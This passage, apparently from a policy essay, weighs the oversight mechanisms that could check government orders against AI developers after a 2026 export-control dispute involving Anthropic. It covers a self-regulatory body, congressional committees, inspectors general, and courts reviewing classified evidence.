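*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation for AI safety and security. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the obvious precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. This private body writes rules for brokers and disciplines them. The SEC has to approve its rules, and a broker it penalises can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

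A similar body for AI could make selective use harder if officials had to bring their complaints to it first. Its engineers could have checked the Fable jailbreak within days and tried the same technique on GPT-5.5. But those engineers would have come from companies that gain when a competitor has to withdraw its model. Established companies could also write rules that suit their own products or that newcomers could not afford to follow.

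In another industry, a company used a safety committee against a competitor. In the 1970s an official of McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for a boiler safety device, also sat on the engineering committee that interpreted the safety code. He helped arrange a committee letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. The rival, Hydrolevel, went out of business. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the engineering society that ran the committee liable under antitrust law.

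The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are a board with a majority from outside the industry, a ban on judging a direct competitor, and a right of appeal to a public agency. They help only if the outsiders know enough to challenge the companies' engineers. Allowing appeals to a public agency also reintroduces political influence, because the president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies.

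Antitrust law could make companies reluctant to take part in the Accord, which has its signatories meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A Senate bill, AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), would set out how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Any protection should cover sharing a newly found jailbreak but not agreeing on whose model may go on sale.

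### Congressional committees

A congressional committee can demand documents, question officials under oath and see classified evidence. Members do not need security clearances, although their staff do. The law also requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees informed of significant intelligence activities. A committee cannot cancel an order, but officials know that Congress can cut an agency's budget or change the law.

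Most of this power belongs to the majority party, which normally controls committee subpoenas and can therefore block an inquiry into the administration of a president from its own party. The minority can write letters, as the five Democratic senators did in August, but officials can ignore them. The export-control law, however, lets the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction request information that the Commerce Department obtained under that law. This may include what Anthropic submitted in June, but probably not what officials said to one another about the company.

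Even a valid subpoena can take a long time to enforce. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 but did not question him until June 2021, after a new president had taken office. If someone refuses to testify, Congress can refer them for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to bring charges.

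Jurisdiction is another problem, because separate committees oversee CAISI, export controls, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and no single committee would naturally have followed the whole dispute with Anthropic. Kessler identified the model's evaluators when he testified in July, but the controls had already ended. An agency could send all the relevant committees the findings behind any order against a developer within a few days, with classified parts going only to members and cleared staff. This would not delay the order, and the minority would get the findings without needing the majority's help.

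### Inspectors general

Inspectors general can see files that a company suing for selective prosecution usually cannot get. They have access to their own agency's records and can subpoena documents from outside the government. They can recommend changes or discipline but cannot overturn a decision. The Commerce Department's inspector general could compare how officials handled Fable and GPT-5.5, and the Pentagon's could examine why Emil Michael wrote the risk assessment on Anthropic.

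An inspector general investigating political pressure can be denied relevant testimony, as happened in an earlier dispute over a technology company. In 2019 the Pentagon gave Microsoft a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon, which had also bid, claimed that it lost because President Trump disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos. The Pentagon inspector general's office reported in April 2020 that the officials who chose Microsoft did not appear to have been pressured. But it could not be certain, because Pentagon lawyers had told several witnesses not to answer questions about their communications with the White House.

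The same obstacle would probably come up in the June case, because White House aides took part in the discussions and the White House has no inspector general. The Defense Secretary, unlike the Commerce Secretary, can stop his inspector general from pursuing some matters for national security reasons, although Congress must then receive an explanation. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in 2025.

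These investigations are usually too slow to help a company while its model is off the market. They can still deter an official who cares about his reputation, and their findings can help the next company that goes to court. Congress could require a short review within 60 days of any order that names a single developer. It could limit the review to whether officials followed their own procedure and compared the model with its rivals, which would take much less time than investigating their motives.

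### Judges and secret evidence

Courts are the strongest of these checks because a judge can suspend an order while a case continues. Federal judges do not need security clearances, and they can read classified evidence in private. But they may still rule too late for a frontier developer. Anthropic won its preliminary injunction in the Pentagon case 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a court. Lin's final judgment came after 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's decision after 200. If Anthropic had sued over the June order on the day it arrived, and a ruling had again taken 17 days, it would have come on 29 June, one day before the government lifted the controls.

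Surveillance law offers a model for letting officials act at once while giving the company a prompt court review. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve wiretapping a suspected foreign agent without a warrant but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule would have let Lutnick restrict Fable on 12 June but required him to bring his evidence to a judge by 19 June. Only the judge and a few people with security clearance would see the secret evidence.

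Critics of the surveillance court point out that it approves nearly every application, partly because it normally hears only the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. A judge who heard only from the Commerce Department about Fable could easily miss similar errors.

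Several legal systems deal with this by giving a security-cleared lawyer access to the secret evidence. The American surveillance court can appoint outside lawyers to advise it in important cases. Britain uses special advocates, who argue for a person in closed hearings but generally cannot discuss the secret evidence with that person. This restriction would be a serious handicap in a dispute over an AI model, because the lawyer might not know which technical claims to challenge.

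A court could reduce the problem by clearing one or two of the developer's engineers as well, and ordering the government to give the company an unclassified summary of the test. In June, such an engineer could have checked whether the jailbreak revealed anything new and asked whether the government had tried the same thing on GPT-5.5.
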